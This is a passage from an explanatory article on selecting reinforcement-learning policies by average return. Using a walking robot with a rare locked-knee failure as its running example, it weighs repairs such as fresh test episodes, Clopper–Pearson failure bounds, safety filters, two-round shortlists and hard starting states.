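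They then tested this on a simulated robot that puts a lid on a box. In one version, they added small random errors to all the robot's actions, and in the other they added larger errors only at critical moments, such as when it was aligning the lid. The average error rose by about 2.5% in both versions, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first and by 40 in the second.

Their alternative gives each action a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1. An action scores 1 if it differs from the recording by no more than successful episodes differ from one another in similar situations. The score for a whole recording of $T$ steps is

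$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u .$$

Because of the product, one bad action lowers the value of every later step. Suppose a policy scores 1 on every step of a 100-step recording except the 20th, where it scores 0.1. The ordinary average of its action scores is 0.99, but $S$ is 0.27.

When the recordings were expert demonstrations held out of training, the new score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the checkpoints' success rates across eight simulated tasks. The mean squared error of the actions had an average correlation of −0.22, so it tended slightly to rank worse checkpoints above better ones. But success rate is an average over episodes, so a score that predicts it well can still miss a rare failure.

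All of these are research papers, and AI companies may choose the checkpoints they release in other ways.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader can judge a selected policy much better with a few more numbers. For a walking robot chosen from a thousand candidates, the engineer could report the following:

| Information | Example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 1,000 (5 settings, 10 seeds, 20 checkpoints) | How much luck the winning score may include |
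| Selection rule | Highest average return | Whether a dangerous episode could have ruled a policy out |
| Selection and test episodes | 5 per candidate, then 3,000 new ones for the winner | How rare a failure the tests could detect |
| Worst test episode | Return of −10,000, from a locked knee | How bad a failure can be |
| Failures per test episode | 2 in 3,000 | How often failures happen |
| Results for every seed | Average return and number of failures for each of the 10 | Whether the algorithm produces good policies reliably |

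The number of failures means little without the number of episodes, and even with both, the true failure rate can be very uncertain. Two failures in 3,000 episodes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 12,000 to one in 400. A longer test also has more chances to include a very bad episode, so the worst result depends partly on the test's length. The engineer should decide what counts as a failure before the test begins, so that she can't explain away a bad episode afterwards.

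Researchers already have most of these numbers and could report them without running anything new. Only the long test of every seed would require extra runs, and even a shorter test would be useful if researchers published each seed's selection score next to its number of failures. Others could then combine results from many papers and check whether the policies with the highest scores fail more often than the rest.

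## When is the average a sound basis for choice, and what repairs it?

Choosing by average return has advantages. Policies are trained to maximise expected return, and the mean evaluation return estimates that quantity. The estimate is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance. Multiplying the true mean by 10,000 also gives the expected total return over 10,000 crossings, which doesn't work with a median or percentile.

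The mean also reflects the full size of a catastrophe. Under policy B, the knee locks in one episode in a thousand, which lowers B's true mean to 94.9, below policy A's 100. But B's median, interquartile mean and 10th percentile are all higher than A's. With enough episodes, the mean ranks the two policies correctly, while the other three measures rank them wrongly no matter how long the test is.

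Choosing by the average over validation episodes usually beats keeping the last policy. Echevarrieta and colleagues also scored each rule's choice from 0, for the worst policy in the run so far, to 1, for the best. Because validation uses extra simulator time, they held it to a harder standard, the best policy that training could have produced with that time. Validation's median score was still at least 0.75 in all 21 combinations of task and training phase. Keeping the last policy reached that level in 20 of the 21, so the gain from validation is often modest.

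Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, support the plain average in a different setting, experiments in which a firm tries several options and adopts the best. Let $\hat{R}$ be the winner's measured average, $\mu_w$ its true mean and $\mu^*$ the highest true mean among the options. Then

$$(\hat{R} - \mu_w) - (\hat{R} - \mu^*) = \mu^* - \mu_w .$$

The right-hand side is the *regret*, the amount the firm loses by not adopting the best option. It depends only on which option the firm picks, not on the score it reports. Based on their simulations, they recommend picking the option with the highest uncorrected average to keep regret low whenever the options really differ. Corrections for the winner's curse are useful for the reported score, but the firm doesn't need them to choose. However, their model gives every option the same variance, whereas B's variance is about a thousand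 times A's.

### Four conditions

The average is enough for a deployment decision if four conditions hold:

- The reward includes the harm at its real size.
- The engineer runs enough episodes for the harm to occur in them.
- The test matches deployment in its starting states, noise and episode length.
- Whoever suffers a loss can make it good and carry on.

A program that plays video games usually meets all four conditions, while a walking robot may meet none of them. For the game-playing program, the score is all that matters, games take little compute to run, the test is the game itself, and a lost game has no effect on the next one.

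Weighting harm correctly is difficult because somebody has to decide how many fast crossings are worth one fall. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) offers some protection against badly chosen weights when an agent learns from recorded data. The user chooses weights for several rewards, such as speed and safety, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. But it considers only policies that are very likely to do at least about as well as the existing policy on each reward separately. If the engineer gives falls too little weight, she should still get a robot that falls hardly more than her present one, but it could still be dangerous if the present one is.

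### When a catastrophe ends the deployment

Scoring the loss of a robot as −10,000 in B's returns assumes that somebody can pay for a new one and start again. If a replacement costs 10,000 points and the engineer always buys one, she earns 94.9 points per crossing in the long run. If it costs 4,000, she earns about 100.9, and B is the better choice.

Suppose instead that there is no replacement, so a locked knee ends the deployment. The chance that B is still walking after $n$ episodes is $0.999^n$, which falls to one half when

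$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.999} \approx 693 .$$

At one crossing every ten minutes, half of these deployments are over in less than five days. After 3,000 episodes, 95% are over.

The average per episode is a poor guide to such a deployment. If the fatal crossing has a return of 0, B averages 104.9 points per episode while it lasts, compared with A's 100. But in a deployment planned for $N$ crossings, B's expected total is

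$$105\sum_{k=1}^{N} 0.999^k = 105 \times 999 \times (1 - 0.999^N),$$

while A's is $100N$. B has the higher total only if $N$ is 97 or less. Over 10,000 planned crossings, A's expected total is 1,000,000 and B's is about 105,000.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, yet a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed eventually. By the same calculation as for B, half of these robots are destroyed within 69 trips, and the safe route has the higher expected total in any deployment of 23 trips or more.

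Baumann and colleagues call a reward process *ergodic* if one agent's average over a very long time equals the average over many agents at one moment. The delivery robot's rewards aren't ergodic, because a destroyed robot earns nothing after that. But the expected total reward over a whole deployment is also an average, and it favours the safer policy in both examples. An engineer who knows how long her robot has to last could treat a whole deployment as one episode, although each episode might take 10,000 crossings to simulate.

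Even that average can mislead when gains and losses multiply. In another of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a player starts with 100 points and bets everything on a coin flip each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round and reaches about 13,000 points after 100 rounds. But a player with the typical result of 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a point left. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

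### Fresh episodes for the winner

The simplest repair is to test the selected policy on new episodes and report its average on those instead of the average that led to its selection. In a simulator, this takes modest extra computation because only one policy needs the new episodes. Choosing among 1,000 candidates with five episodes each takes 5,000 episodes, and testing the selected policy on 3,000 more adds 60%.

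If data are scarce, though, every episode the engineer reserves for the test leaves one fewer for choosing a policy. Berman and colleagues also warn that corrections for the winner's curse tend to make estimates more variable. A firm may then be unable to tell whether the winner is better than what it already has.

A fresh test corrects the score, but it usually won't reveal a catastrophe that happens less than about once in a test of that length. What the engineer can work out is how high the failure rate could still be. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect, use an exact calculation called the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ failures in $N$ independent episodes, the bound is the failure rate $p$ at which so few failures would have a probability of only $\delta$:

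$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j} = \delta .$$

With no failures, this reduces to $(1-p)^N = \delta$. The usual interval based on a normal distribution is useless here because its width is zero.

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes without a failure, 90% confidence | Episodes without a failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
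| 1 in 100,000 | about 230,000 | about 300,000 |

A single failure during the test raises the 2,995 to about 4,740.

These figures apply to one policy tested once. If the winner fails, the engineer may test the runner-up, then the next policy, until one passes. Each policy like B has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe, so if she tests ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the chance that any of the ten passes at 5%, she would need to test each for about 5,300 episodes.

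*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which addresses a related problem in training language models, uses one set of data to choose a candidate model and another to test its safety. Repeated checks on the first set can make a candidate look more likely to pass the safety test than it is, so the method requires an extra safety margin when choosing the candidate.

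### The same starting states for every candidate

When every candidate faces the same terrain and starting positions, much of the luck cancels out of the comparison. If two policies have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their returns from the same starts have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{R}_A - \bar{R}_B) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, five shared starts are as informative as 50 separate ones.

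Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in an economic simulator by comparing government policies with and without a universal basic income. Both versions used the same 22 seeds, and the correlations between their results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.097 to 0.018 with the runs treated as independent and −0.052 to −0.027 with them paired. The seeds controlled training as well as evaluation, so these correlations may not hold for finished policies that share only their starting states.

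Evaluating two policies from the same starting conditions takes almost no extra work, but it makes the comparison noisier if their returns are negatively correlated, for example because terrain that suits one robot's gait trips the other.

Sharing starts can also help the wrong policy, B, win. In a five-episode comparison with separate starts, B beats A 78% of the time. With shared starts, B wins 99% of the time if the policies' ordinary returns have a correlation of 0.9 and the knee still locks at random, because sharing removes most of the ordinary noise that sometimes let A win. The engineer therefore needs to combine shared starts with a method for finding the catastrophe.

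### A safety filter before the ranking

A filter like the one in the insulin experiment rejects every candidate that broke a safety rule during testing, and the engineer then ranks the rest by average return. The filter works even if the reward leaves out the harm, as long as the simulator records it.

The engineer has to define a violation before seeing the results, and the definition should also cover policies that avoid harm by doing nothing. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a robot that stands still can't pass.

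She also needs a plan in case no candidate passes. *SNPL* (2025), a method for choosing policies from recorded data, picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those that are very likely to meet every safety requirement. If no policy qualifies, it keeps the existing one.

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies a statistical filter to language models. For each candidate, it uses one set of 4,000 prompts to propose a floor, a score that at least 90% of the candidate's answers should reach. It then checks the floors on 2,500 new prompts, correcting for testing many candidates at once. A user can pick the candidate with the highest average among those whose confirmed floor is high enough. In 500 trials with 24 configurations to choose from, the selected configuration's floor was valid in 96.4%, and the method selected none in 2.4%.

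A floor that covers 90% of episodes would favour B, whose 10th percentile is about 92, compared with 87 for A. To detect the locked knee, the floor would have to cover at least 99.9% of episodes. For 1,000 candidates, with a simple correction for that many tests, this would take about 9,900 episodes per candidate, or nearly 10 million in all.

Filters can also reject good policies. A robot with an acceptable failure rate of one in 10,000 episodes has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 episodes. If the filter allows no failures, a longer test rejects more such robots.

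The more serious weakness is that a filter misses any failure that didn't happen during the test, so B usually passes after 100 episodes.

### A longer second round for the leaders

Testing every candidate for thousands of episodes takes a long time, so the engineer can test all of them briefly and then test only the leaders at length. Suppose she runs A and B for 100 episodes each, rejects either one if its knee locks, and then runs any that remain for 3,000 new episodes.

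| Procedure | Chance that she deploys B |
|---|---|
| 100 episodes each, higher average | 90% |
| The same, with the filter | 90% |
| Filter, then 3,000 new episodes each, higher average | 18% |
| The same, with the filter in both rounds | 4.5% |

In the short round, the filter makes no difference, because a single return of −10,000 pulls B's average below A's. It matters in the long round, where B's average can stay above A's after one catastrophe. With the filter in both rounds, B has to complete 3,100 episodes without a locked knee, which has a probability of $0.999^{3100}$, or about 4.5%. If it does, it almost certainly wins, with an average near 105.

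Two rounds also work well for the pool of 18 careful and two risky robots. If the best five advance to the second round, the engineer ends up with a risky robot about 9% of the time, compared with 99% after the first round alone. The procedure takes 17,000 episodes, while running all 20 robots for 3,000 episodes each would take 60,000.

The shortlist can fail badly in a larger pool because she still chooses it by average return. With 90 careful robots and ten risky ones, about nine of the risky robots have a clean record after 100 episodes, and their averages are the highest. The shortlist of five therefore almost always contains only risky robots. There is a 77% chance that all five fail the second round, leaving her with nothing to deploy, and a 23% chance that she deploys a risky robot. If she keeps returning to the pool for the next five until one passes, the chance that she deploys a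 risky robot rises to about 37%.

Choosing part of the shortlist differently can reduce this problem, for example by including the best policy from each random seed or the robot already in use. This helps only if the additions include careful robots.

The engineer should rank the finalists on their second-round averages alone, since their first-round scores include the luck that got them onto the shortlist. If five finalists are equally good, the winner's average will still overstate its true score, but only by about 0.2 points after 3,000 episodes each.

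### Tests from hard starting states

Many of the 3,000 episodes may start from positions where the knee would never lock. Suppose again that 1% of starting states are dangerous for B and lead to a catastrophe a tenth of the time. If the engineer knew which states these were, 30 episodes from them would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. If only one in five of her chosen states were really dangerous, she would need about 150 episodes for a 95% chance, which is a twentieth of the number in the ordinary test.

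She can collect hard states from the failures of earlier checkpoints and rejected candidates, or train a failure predictor to find them, as the humanoid researchers did. She should test all the finalists on the same set. Both methods can miss states that are dangerous only for the winner.

A hard test exaggerates the failure rate, so a filter that allows no failures could reject every candidate. The engineer can either allow a set number of failures or correct the failure rate with importance weights.

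GS and colleagues make tests harder by adding noise to the policy's observations and actions. They repeat the test at many combinations of noise levels to map where the policy remains reliable. This checks whether a policy can cope with worse sensors and motors than the simulator's, but each combination needs its own episodes. On a five-by-five grid of noise levels, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 20 with 90% confidence takes at least 1,125 episodes, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes more than 57,000.

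### Scores that replace the average

*For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TD7, an algorithm that holds each policy fixed for up to 20 episodes and scores it by its lowest return instead of its average. TD7 stops testing a policy as soon as one return falls below the stored policy's minimum, so it wastes few episodes on poor policies. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an average over as many trials as possible would be ideal, but they chose the minimum to penalise unstable policies when episodes are few. On five simulated robots, both rules led to about the same final average return, but this comparison didn't measure rare failures. Twenty episodes of B include no catastrophe 98% of the time, and B's lowest ordinary return is typically five points above A's. The minimum would therefore still favour B in about 75% of comparisons, while the average would favour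 it in 92%.

Flageat and colleagues instead recommend a *lower confidence bound*,

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi ,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the policy's typical return, $\sigma_\pi$ is the spread of its returns and the user sets $\alpha$ to reflect how much steadiness matters. Without a catastrophe in the test, A and B have about the same spread, so B tends to lead whatever the value of $\alpha$. Flageat and colleagues measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which one catastrophe barely changes. For small numbers of episodes, they also suggest the median as the typical return, and B could then keep its lead even after its knee had locked. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, use a score with a similar weakness to decide when training should go back to an earlier checkpoint. They count how often the current policy's returns beat the earlier one's in pairwise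 comparisons, so a return of −10,000 counts the same as any other lost comparison.
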